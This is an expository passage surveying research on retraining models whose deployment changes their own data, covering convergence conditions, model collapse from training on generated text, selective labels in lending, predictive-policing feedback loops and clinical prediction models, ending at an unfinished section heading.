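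In practice a bank would refit sooner. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. If a unit of change in either one moves the new data by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, latest-only retraining converges when

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{L}{m}\right)<1.$$

This condition is stricter than the original one. Suppose the loss is squared error and each outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the previous outcome plus 0.6 times the prediction. Refitting sets the prediction to the previous outcome, so each new outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one, and the sequence diverges. The original condition would have allowed this case, because for squared error it only requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1.

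The condition is stricter because reactions build up. If the bank left one model in place, its effect on the data would grow each round until a unit change in the model moved the outcome by $0.6/(1-0.6) = 1.5$. In general, the long-run effect is up to $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in the original condition gives the stricter one.

A delay in people's reactions does less harm on its own. Brown and colleagues also studied a population of $k$ equal groups, where the first group responds to the current model, the second to the one before, and so on. This spreads the total reaction over time without making it larger, and the original condition $\varepsilon < m/L$ is still enough for retraining to settle down.

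Brown and colleagues used the simulated bank and three groups to compare refitting in every round with waiting until every group had caught up with the current model. Waiting needed fewer refits at moderate $\varepsilon$, but refitting every round always took less time overall. At $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 25, both methods reached high accuracy long before the parameters stopped moving, so a model that is still changing may already be good enough to use. At 75, accuracy rose much more slowly with waiting. They saw no clear advantage in fairness for either method, although they had expected waiting to be fairer to the slow groups. At $\varepsilon = 25$, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest with constant refitting, and 2.09% more with waiting.

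### Deploying every update or saving them up

Another reason to wait is that data arrive one example at a time. The 2020 paper's finite-sample guarantee needed a number of examples per round that grows exponentially with the data's dimension. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly after each example. An engineer can update a model this way without deploying it, and only deployment changes the data. *Greedy deployment* releases the model after every update, while *lazy deployment* makes many updates on data from one released model before releasing the next.

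Greedy and lazy deployment both reach the stable model when $\varepsilon L/m < 1$. Greedy deployment behaves like ordinary gradient descent on a loss whose curvature is $m-\varepsilon L$ instead of $m$. When people react weakly, the difference is negligible. When $m = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, only a tenth of the curvature is left, and progress is slow. Lazy deployment keeps the full curvature between releases because the data distribution does not change. With enough updates per release, it follows nearly the same path as latest-only retraining.

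The two methods also differ in how many examples and releases they need. To reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001 from the stable model, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 examples and as many releases. If the number of examples between releases grows with the square of the round number, the bound for lazy deployment is about 100 releases and a million examples. Faster growth reduces the number of examples towards 10,000. For a bank that has plenty of data but must test each release and explain it to customers, lazy deployment is the better choice.

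Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. When the task was to estimate an average that moved with the published estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. In the credit simulator, where $m/L$ was about 0.01, greedy deployment did better at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Lazy deployment did far better at $\varepsilon = 100$, which is well outside the range the theorem covers.

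### Data that the model does not move

Usually some of the data doesn't depend on which model the bank deploys. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies a mixture in which a share $w$ of the data is independent of the model. The error is then multiplied by $(1-w)\,\varepsilon L/m$ each round. In the example with feedback of −1.2, if a quarter of the data were independent of the model, this factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and retraining would converge. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the basic convergence argument to nested training problems spread over many data holders.

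The independent data can have trends of their own, in which case the stable model moves from round to round and retraining has to track it. Lee and Zrnic compare the learner with whatever model is stable in each round and prove that the total extra loss is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model travels. Slow drift adds little to this bound, but if the world changes abruptly every round, the bound is too large to be much use.

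They illustrated this with data on 30,000 credit-card customers, mixing simulated people who adapted to the model with others who did not. A larger share of people who did not adapt made retraining work better if their features stayed the same, but worse if their features changed at random every round.

### When the model's influence is strong

On many platforms the model's influence is one of the main causes of the outcome. An example is a video site that predicts watch times and promotes the clips with the longest ones. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), the average outcome has two parts:

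$$\text{mean outcome} \;=\; a\,f^*(x) + b\,f(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the deployed prediction for clip $x$, and $f^*(x)$ is a *stable signal*, a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the clip's quality. The number $a$ is positive, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback.

If quality accounts for 10% of the outcome and the prediction for 90%, then $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, and ordinary retraining still converges to exactly $f^*$. Convergence is slow because the initial error shrinks by only 10% per round. Once $b$ reaches 1, ordinary retraining no longer converges. Hardt therefore adds a penalty to the squared loss, minimising $(f(x)-y)^2 + \delta f(x)^2$ with $\delta \ge 0$.

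The update follows from considering one clip at a time. Let $\mu$ be the clip's mean watch time under the deployed model and $v$ the new prediction. Variation around the mean adds a constant to the loss, so the refit minimises $(v-\mu)^2 + \delta v^2$. The derivative is zero at $v = \mu/(1+\delta)$, which gives

$$f_{t+1} \;=\; \frac{a\,f^* + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

When $|b| < 1+\delta$, the error shrinks by a factor of $|b|/(1+\delta)$ per round, and the predictions approach $\frac{a}{1+\delta-b}\,f^*$.

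With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $\delta = 6$, the update is $f_{t+1} = (f^* + 3f_t)/7$, and its limit is $f^*/4$. Suppose one clip has quality 8 and another has quality 4, but the first model predicts 1 and 4 respectively, which ranks them in the wrong order.

| Refits | Better clip, with penalty | Worse clip, with penalty | Better clip, no penalty | Worse clip, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
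| 1 | 1.57 | 2.29 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.55 | 41 | 52 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 131 | 160 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.10 | 401 | 484 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | none | none |

With the penalty, the ranking is right after two refits. Without it, the predictions explode and the initial mistake is never undone.

The model still ranks the clips correctly at the limit, because each prediction is the same positive multiple of the clip's quality. The scale is not preserved, since that multiple depends on $\delta$ and $b$ as well as on $a$. The model predicts watch times of 2 and 1, but the real averages are $8 + 3\times 2 = 14$ and $4 + 3\times 1 = 7$, so the predictions are too low by a factor of $1+\delta = 7$. The site can use them to choose which clip to show, but not to forecast watch time. It could multiply them by seven for its own records, but deploying the larger numbers would change the watch times again.

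Convergence is expected here because, for a single clip, the penalty raises the curvature $m$ from 2 to 14. With $\varepsilon = 3$ and $L = 2$, the factor $\varepsilon L/m$ is then $6/14$, the same $3/7$ as in the update. Perdomo and colleagues had also suggested a quadratic penalty to make retraining converge. Hardt adds an account of where the process ends up and a proof that it gets there even if deployment drastically changes how often people watch each clip.

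Two refits are enough to measure the feedback strength $b$. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the stable signal, so each change in the prediction is $b/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change. The better clip's prediction rises by 0.571 and then by 0.245, a ratio of $3/7$. Multiplying by $1+\delta = 7$ gives $b = 3$, and substituting this into the update gives $a f^* = 8$. The calculation works even if the model is far from converging or never converges, but it assumes exact averages and a constant feedback strength. With limited data, the changes soon become too small to distinguish from noise.

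Hardt notes that one can then skip further retraining and compute the stable model of the original loss without the penalty, $\frac{a}{1-b}\,f^*$. The result is sensible for $b = 0.5$, but for $b = 3$ it gives watch times of −4 and −2, which are negative and in the wrong order. These values still satisfy the definition of stability, since $8 + 3\times(-4) = -4$, so a stable model is not necessarily useful.

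If only the ranking matters, the site can instead rescale all predictions together to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then converges to that of $f^*$ for any positive $b$, unless the first model is exactly opposite to $f^*$. Stronger feedback only slows convergence. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and $f^*$ by at most $b/(a+b)$, which is $3/4$ in the example.

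These results depend heavily on the feedback being linear and equally strong for every clip. Linearity is easier to relax. For yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, the same update holds under logistic loss if the log-odds of a click are linear in the deployed score. With unequal feedback, the predictions can still converge, but they may rank the clips in the wrong order. If the clip of quality 8 had no feedback and the clip of quality 4 had $b = 5$, the penalised predictions would approach $8/7 \approx 1.14$ and $4/2 = 2$, so the worse clip would rank higher. This could easily happen on a real site, where a place at the top of the page probably matters more for some kinds of video than for others.

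The other main assumption is shared support, meaning that deployment may make a clip rarer in the data but never remove it. The derivation is done separately for each clip, so it requires watch times for every clip. A site that stops showing clips with low predictions no longer collects watch times for those clips.

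## Should old data be kept when the model is retrained?

Keeping old data can make repeated retraining settle in cases where retraining on only the latest data never does. Suppose a school uses a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as every student's predicted chance of graduating, and gives extra help if $\theta$ is 1/2 or less. Suppose also that students who get help always graduate and the others never do. The outcome is then 1 (graduation) if the deployed $\theta$ is 1/2 or less, and 0 otherwise. The 2020 paper on performative prediction gives this example without the school. Farina and Perdomo compare it with public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which students get help.

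Suppose the school uses latest-only retraining with squared loss. If the first prediction is 0, everyone gets help and graduates, so the next prediction is 1. Then nobody gets help, nobody graduates, and the prediction goes back to 0. The prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is always as wrong as possible.

Accumulated retraining averages the past outcomes instead, so its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. The squared error approaches 1/4, the lowest performative risk that any single model can have here. But 1/2 is not a stable model, because if the school always deployed it, everyone would graduate, and a refit on that data would predict 1. No other single model is stable in this example either. The outcomes also keep alternating, because every second prediction is slightly above 1/2. But as the rounds go on, a random choice among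 all the models deployed so far gets closer to being a stable mixture.

Averaging also helps when people react smoothly. In the earlier example with feedback of −1.2, where latest-only retraining diverged, accumulated retraining gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, and converges to the stable model at about 0.455. More generally, if each unit of prediction moves the outcome by $b$, latest-only retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by $b$ every round. Accumulated retraining takes steps only $1/t$ as large, so in round $t$ it multiplies the distance by

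$$1-\frac{1-b}{t}.$$

Over many rounds, the distance then changes roughly as $t^{-(1-b)}$. With $b=-1.2$, it shrinks quickly, as $t^{-2.2}$. With $b=1.2$, it grows as $t^{0.2}$, so the predictions still diverge, but more slowly. With $b=0.9$, latest-only retraining removes 10% of the distance per round, while under accumulated retraining the distance shrinks very slowly, as $t^{-0.1}$. Old data therefore helps when refits overreact, but it slows convergence when each refit already moves in the right direction by too little.

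### Weighting past rounds

Retraining can use only the newest round, weight all rounds equally, or do something in between. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies refitting on any weighted combination of past rounds, with weights that add up to 1. The weights apply to whole rounds, unlike methods that reweight individual data points by the probability of the action taken. All these schemes have the same stable models as retraining on only the newest round, so the weights affect only whether and how fast the learner reaches one.

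Their main result uses a different constant from the $\varepsilon L/m$ in the convergence theorem for latest-only retraining. They measure changes in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which compares how probable the same data points are under two distributions. They also measure the curvature $m$ with respect to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. If $M$ is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, the constant is

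$$c=\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M}{m}.$$

Latest-only retraining converges if $c$ is below 1, and for any larger value Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem where it does not.

If each refit uses an equal mix of the last two rounds, consecutive training sets share half their data, which damps the change from one refit to the next. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that each change in the predictions is at most $\frac{\sqrt3}{2}c \approx 0.866\,c$ times the larger of the two changes before it. The changes die out if this factor is below 1, so the limit on $c$ rises from 1 to $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.155$. Since $c$ grows with the square root of $\varepsilon$, the data can be about a third more sensitive to the deployed model than the old limit allowed. This comparison assumes that deployment makes no kind of input much rarer than it was at the start. Their proof also covers longer windows, but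 two rounds give the best limit so far.

They also proved a limit on how much any weighting can speed up convergence. Under the assumptions of the original theorem, there is a problem where latest-only retraining multiplies the error by exactly $\varepsilon L/m$ each round, and another where no weighting can achieve a factor below half of that. If $\varepsilon L/m = 0.9$, latest-only retraining may need 44 rounds to make the error a hundred times smaller. Ignoring constants, no weighting can guarantee the same reduction in fewer than about 6 rounds. Under the chi-squared assumptions, the best possible factor is about $0.42\,c$. These bounds limit the speed of convergence, but they do not settle how strongly people can react before every weighting fails.

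Khorsandi and colleagues tested different windows on a simulated lender, using real credit records and an invented rule for how applicants react. The higher an applicant's predicted risk, the more likely the simulator was to replace the features that applicants can manipulate with a new random draw. The researchers measured how much a model's loss changed when the data reacted to its deployment, averaging over 500 runs per method. Widening the window from one round to two cut this change nearly in half, especially early on, and some advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows helped less and less, and using half the history did about as well as using all of it. Time and memory grow in proportion to the window, so a short window gets much of the benefit while using less of both. A small change in loss shows that the loop is close to settling, but the loss itself may still be high.

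### Language models trained on model-written text

A language model changes its future training data when people publish its text online and developers later collect that text. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *model collapse*, but they disagree about how much quality must be lost for the term to apply.

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training text, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process, with five runs per setting.

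*Perplexity* is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the average perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds contained none of the original data, the models still learned part of the task but performed worse, by "20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the models without original data trained for five passes over the data and the others for ten.

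Later models produced more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. Random sampling alone can cause the loss of variety. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only counts sentences would then give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues similarly proved that if a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to samples of the same size from the previous curve, its width eventually shrinks to zero.

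*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding old data with keeping it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each later round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model either on that dataset alone or on the old and new data together. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, the experiment measured drift from a starting dataset rather than from human writing.

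They also analysed a linear regression that generates its own training outcomes. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times the first model's. If the learner keeps everything, the data from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool. Its noise affects the model with weight $1/i$, which contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total is

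$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\;<\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times the first model's error, however many rounds there are. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this bound beyond linear regression.

A larger training set might explain the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old data with a generated dataset as large as the full pool. The table shows the linear theory next to the results for a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, whose loss in the first round was 1.82.

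| Training data | Squared error after 10 rounds in the linear theory (first round = 1) | GPT-2 loss in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text, same size | 10 | 2.39 |
| Latest model's text, growing with the rounds | 2.93 | 2.18 |
| Everything so far | 1.55 | 1.74 |

When new data replaced old data, the loss reached 2.91 by round 10. When all the data was kept, the results were as good as or better than the first model's for every language model tested. Part of the improvement may come from extra training, since one pass over a larger pool involves more updates. For example, training the first model on a fifth of the data for three passes instead of one lowered its loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

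The results for images were less clear, because an image generator's test error still rose when the researchers kept all the old data, although much more slowly than when they replaced it. The generated faces also lost minor details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

### What counts as collapse

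Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, researchers trained an image generator on a growing mix of real and generated faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, reading the same graph, said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

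Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the results of Shumailov and colleagues. In an earlier version of the language-model experiment, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is not collapse if collapse means an error that grows without limit. For the bell curve, the distance from the original does grow without limit, but this is because the centre of the curve takes a random step in every round, not because the curve gets narrower.

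They object more broadly that developers do not throw away all their old data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. This is a good objection to experiments that replace all the old data, though two of the paper's authors had also worked on the accumulation study. Keeping the error bounded is also a fairly modest goal. In the linear theory, a learner that keeps all its data but gets no new text from people never does better than the first model.

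### How slowly a full pool corrects itself

Hardt worked out how fast a model improves when each round adds fresh human text as well as generated text. Hardt assumed that samples are unlimited, that the model exactly reproduces the word frequencies of its training data, and that human and generated text cover the same contexts in the same proportions.

If a learner trains each new model on 10% fresh text and 90% text from the latest model, and discards all other data, the new model has 90% of the previous model's error, because the fresh text adds none. The error then halves in about seven rounds, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

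Now suppose the learner keeps everything. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of human text and $P_t$ the current model's distribution. Because the model fits its training data perfectly, the pool of $N_t$ units also has the distribution $P_t$. Each round adds $g$ generated units and $r$ fresh ones. The generated units have the distribution $P_t$ too, so they make the pool larger without changing its proportions. The new pool satisfies

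$$N_{t+1}P_{t+1}=(N_t+g)\,P_t+r\,P^*.$$

Dividing by $N_{t+1}=N_t+g+r$ and subtracting $P^*$ gives

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\left(1-\frac{r}{N_{t+1}}\right)(P_t-P^*).$$

The pool grows by $r+g$ units per round, so after many rounds $r/N_{t+1}$ is close to $\frac{r}{r+g}\cdot\frac1t$. The logarithm of the remaining error falls by about this amount each round. Since $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1t$ is roughly $\ln t$, the error itself falls as

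$$t^{-r/(r+g)}.$$

This is the same rate as for the single number with feedback $b$, where $b$ is now the generated share $g/(r+g)$. With $r=1$ and $g=9$, the error falls as $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many rounds.

| Fresh share of the new data | Rounds to halve the error, training on fresh text and the latest model's text | Factor by which the rounds must grow to halve the error, keeping everything |
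|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 3 | 16 |
| 10% | 7 | 1,024 |

For example, suppose people follow a certain phrase with a particular word 50% of the time, but the first model does so only 30% of the time. With 10% fresh text and no old data, the model uses the word about 40% of the time after seven rounds. If the learner keeps all the old data, and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, the model uses the word only about 33% of the time after seven rounds and takes roughly 1,500 rounds to reach 40%.

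The pool changes slowly because each round's fresh human text is a shrinking share of it. By round 100, one new unit of human text joins about 1,000 old units. Human text still makes up about a tenth of everything added since the start, but the rest comes from models that were nearly as wrong as the first.

### Sampling noise and old errors

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping old data protects a model, while Hardt found that it hinders one. Both are right because they consider different errors. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the starting data was correct by definition and the danger was new sampling noise. Hardt's analysis has no sampling noise, but the starting model is wrong.

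Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show what happens when a learner discards old data but has only limited samples. Their simplified language model estimates the probability of each next token by counting. If a share $\alpha$ of each batch is fresh and all batches are the same large size, the expected squared error $R_t$ follows

$$R_t \approx R_0+(1-\alpha)^2R_{t-1}.$$

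Here $R_0$ is the squared error of the first model, which trained only on human text. Each new batch adds as much noise as the first one did, and with 10% fresh text the model also inherits 81% of the previous squared error. The total rises towards $R_0/(1-0.81)\approx5.3\,R_0$. So if the first model was good, the same mix that halved an old error in seven rounds eventually raises the squared error to more than five times its initial value. Larger batches reduce the noise. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the error goes to zero if the fresh share stays above some fixed level and the batches keep growing, however slowly.

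Pooling old and new data averages out the noise even if the batches stay the same size. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) repeatedly fitted a bell curve to a pool of real and generated samples without knowing which were which. They proved that the squared error of the estimated centre never exceeds twice the first model's, however much of the new data is generated. In their setting, with large batches of equal size and 10% fresh real data, the error peaks in the fourth round at about 1.2 times the first model's and then slowly declines.

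They also found that the pooled estimate converges to the truth if and only if the ratio of new real samples to current pool size, summed over all rounds, is infinite. Hardt's analysis leads to the same condition. Any constant share of real data in each new batch satisfies it, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough. With equal batches, a share that falls as $1/\ln t$ is enough, but one that falls as $1/\sqrt t$ is not. If the learner discards old data, $1/\sqrt t$ would be enough, ignoring sampling noise. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses neural networks to simulate a similar case, in which every round adds clean data but its share keeps falling.

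Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimated centre converges at the best possible rate if less than half of the new data is generated. Above half, it converges more slowly, and the rate gets arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%. Hardt's formula suggests why the change comes at one half. The square of an old error falls as $t^{-2r/(r+g)}$, and the squared sampling error of an average falls as $t^{-1}$. These rates are equal when $r=g$. When there is less fresh data than generated data, the old errors shrink more slowly than the sampling error.

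### How much fresh data is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer's result that even a tiny constant share of real data is sufficient describes the limit after infinitely many rounds. A developer who trains a new model once a year will never reach 1,000 rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that a small fixed proportion is not enough. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because a model that is certain to recover eventually can still perform poorly for as long as anyone uses it.

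A stricter result seems to contradict both. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This can happen, for example, when a fixed share of the data always contains the same error, because adding more of the same mixture never averages the error away. In Hardt's pool, by contrast, the generated text improves as the model does. The source of generated text therefore matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In one of its examples, a model trained entirely on another model's output does not collapse, because the other model learns only from stable sources.

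If developers can tell human text from generated text, they can keep all the human text and only the latest model's output, which avoids having to choose between noise and old errors. With one unit of new human text and nine units of generated text per round, the generated share of the training data is 9/10, 9/11, 9/12 and 9/13 in the first four rounds. Under Hardt's assumptions, the remaining error is the product of these shares. It falls to 38% after four rounds, faster than with either of the other methods, and the growing stock of human text keeps sampling noise down.

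Turgeman and Tirer consider exact separation unrealistic for text collected from the web, but even an unreliable filter can help a lot. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for its effect. If 10 of 100 new texts are human, and a classifier keeps 90% of the human texts and 20% of the generated ones, it keeps 9 human and 18 generated texts. This raises the human share from 10% to a third. In a pool that keeps everything that passes the filter, halving the error then takes 8 times as many rounds instead of 1,024 times as many. The filter also discards 73 of the 100 texts, which increases the sampling noise. The calculation assumes that the classifier makes its mistakes at random. If it tends to mistake unusual human writing for generated text, it will remove the rare phrases that a model is already most likely to lose. Classifiers also become less able to separate the two kinds of text as the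 model's writing gets closer to human writing.

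## What can be done when deployment hides or alters the outcomes?

Keeping old data helps when the data include the outcome of each case. But a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital that treats a patient never finds out what would have happened without the treatment.

### Loans that the lender never made

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for the people a decision-maker accepted. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that selective labels can make retraining fail even if nobody reacts to the model.

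The proof uses a small example that can be read as a lender with two types of applicant. Type A makes up 10% of applicants and type B 90%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 3. It gives type A a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and type B one minus that, so raising one probability lowers the other. The lender accepts anyone whose probability is at least 50%.

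If the lender had repayment records for all applicants, the best choice would be $\theta = 0$, which gives both types a 50% predicted chance of repaying. But a lender that starts with any $\theta$ above 0 accepts only type A. These applicants all repay, and refitting on their records sets $\theta$ to 3, which predicts 95% for type A and 5% for type B. Every later refit gives the same result, so the lender keeps rejecting type B applicants, who make up 90% of the total and would all have repaid. The average log loss at $\theta = 3$ is 0.05 on the lender's records but 2.75 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 at $\theta = 0$.

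Valdrighi and colleagues refit the model using real outcomes for accepted applicants and roughly the highest possible expected loss for rejected ones, given what the lender knows about them. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying is between 15% and 25%, and the model being scored predicts 20%. The log loss is 1.61 if the applicant would repay and 0.22 if not, so the expected loss is between 0.43 and 0.57. The refit uses a smooth approximation to the higher figure, which preserves the curvature of the loss.

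Let $\kappa$ be the furthest that one of these cautious refits can land from a refit with complete records. The bound on $\kappa$ gets smaller if the lender rejects fewer people or knows narrower ranges. When $\varepsilon L/m$ is below 1, the models eventually stay within

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\varepsilon L/m}$$

of the stable model that complete records would give. That is $2\kappa$ if $\varepsilon L/m = 0.5$, and $10\kappa$ if it is 0.9. The theorem does not promise that the models stop moving.

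The ranges come from assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. In the simulation, the repayment probability changed by at most 0.15 per unit of difference in the features. So if accepted applicants with certain features repay 60% of the time, a rejected applicant one unit away repays with a probability between 45% and 75%. Old data is useful because each past acceptance can narrow the range for a similar applicant.

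Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants each, in which the model's scores also changed people's credit scores. The average range for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 0.1, and the cautious method performed nearly as well as retraining with complete records. Refitting on accepted applicants alone ended further from the stable model. Khorsandi and colleagues' proposed weighting of past rounds performed almost identically to that refitting, so reusing old data without the ranges did not help.

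The weak point is that the main experiments took the figure of 0.15 as known. In this simulator, raising or lowering it by half left the loss at 0.336. But a real lender with a fixed cut-off can't use accepted applicants to estimate how quickly repayment changes below it. The lender would have to guess, or accept a few low-scoring applicants at random.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

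In predictive policing, the decision about where to send officers affects how many incidents get recorded in each place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

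If patrols find an incident on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%, although allocating them in proportion to crime would send about 52% there. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share can settle anywhere. In an urn model that starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely, so the data would never show that the crime rates are equal.

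The urn goes wrong because it counts crime multiplied by attention. Let $p$ be the current share of patrols that go to A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding an incident on a visit. The expected additions are then $p\lambda_A$ and $(1-p)\lambda_B$. Ensign and colleagues correct this by throwing some records away. They keep an incident from A with probability $1-p$ and one from B with probability $p$, which changes the expected additions to

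$$p(1-p)\,\lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)\,p\,\lambda_B.$$

These are in the right ratio, $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. If an area receives 90% of the patrols, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover there.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests this correction on estimates of drug use in Oakland, comparing the area with the most recorded incidents to the area with the second most. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100% under the ordinary urn but appeared to converge to 56.7% under the corrected urn. Reports from residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduce the error but do not remove it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols.

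The same filter worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's unfiltered allocations varied wildly from run to run. With filtering, they were still noisy but varied around the correct split.

All of this assumes that officers, once in an area, find crime at its true rate. If they record more offences per visit in one neighbourhood than in another with the same amount of crime, the filter preserves that bias. This is a serious limitation, because there is good evidence that real crime records are skewed by area and type of crime.

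### Treatments that make warnings look false

A hospital usually records what happens to its patients, but the outcome may reflect the treatment that a warning triggered. Suppose patients with a certain test result have a 40% risk of death without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and a model triggers treatment when it predicts a risk above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so the hospital treats these patients and 20% die. As in the graduation example, models refitted on only the newest data alternate between predicting 20% and 40%, while models refitted on all the data settle near the 30% cut-off, which is not the patients' risk with or without treatment.

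To decide who should get extra treatment, doctors need to know each patient's risk without it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score, as an example. If someone refitted it directly to population data, it would approximate a patient's risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classes a mortality model as potentially self-fulfilling, which could happen if doctors did less for patients predicted to die.

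Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such feedback with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They always set the alarm to catch 90% of the relevant cases and measured *specificity*, the share of the other patients who don't trigger the alarm.

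| Simulated use | Result |
|---|---|
| Deploy a mortality model, then retrain it once | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Deploy a kidney-injury model, then train a new mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% |
| Deploy both models together | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second result means that a hospital can spoil the data for a model it hasn't built yet. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. They assumed the treatment effects, so the percentages show what could happen under a range of conditions, and a real hospital might see less damage.

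Retraining can still help with changes that the model did not cause. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* simulated the use, from 2018 to 2023, of a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was admitted above one who was not. Because the deployment was simulated, the predictions could not influence admissions. Where predictions do influence outcomes, old records may be valuable because they include patients from before the model was deployed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of feedback loops in healthcare in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data. But these older records become outdated as medicine changes.

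### The Wisconsin early-warning system

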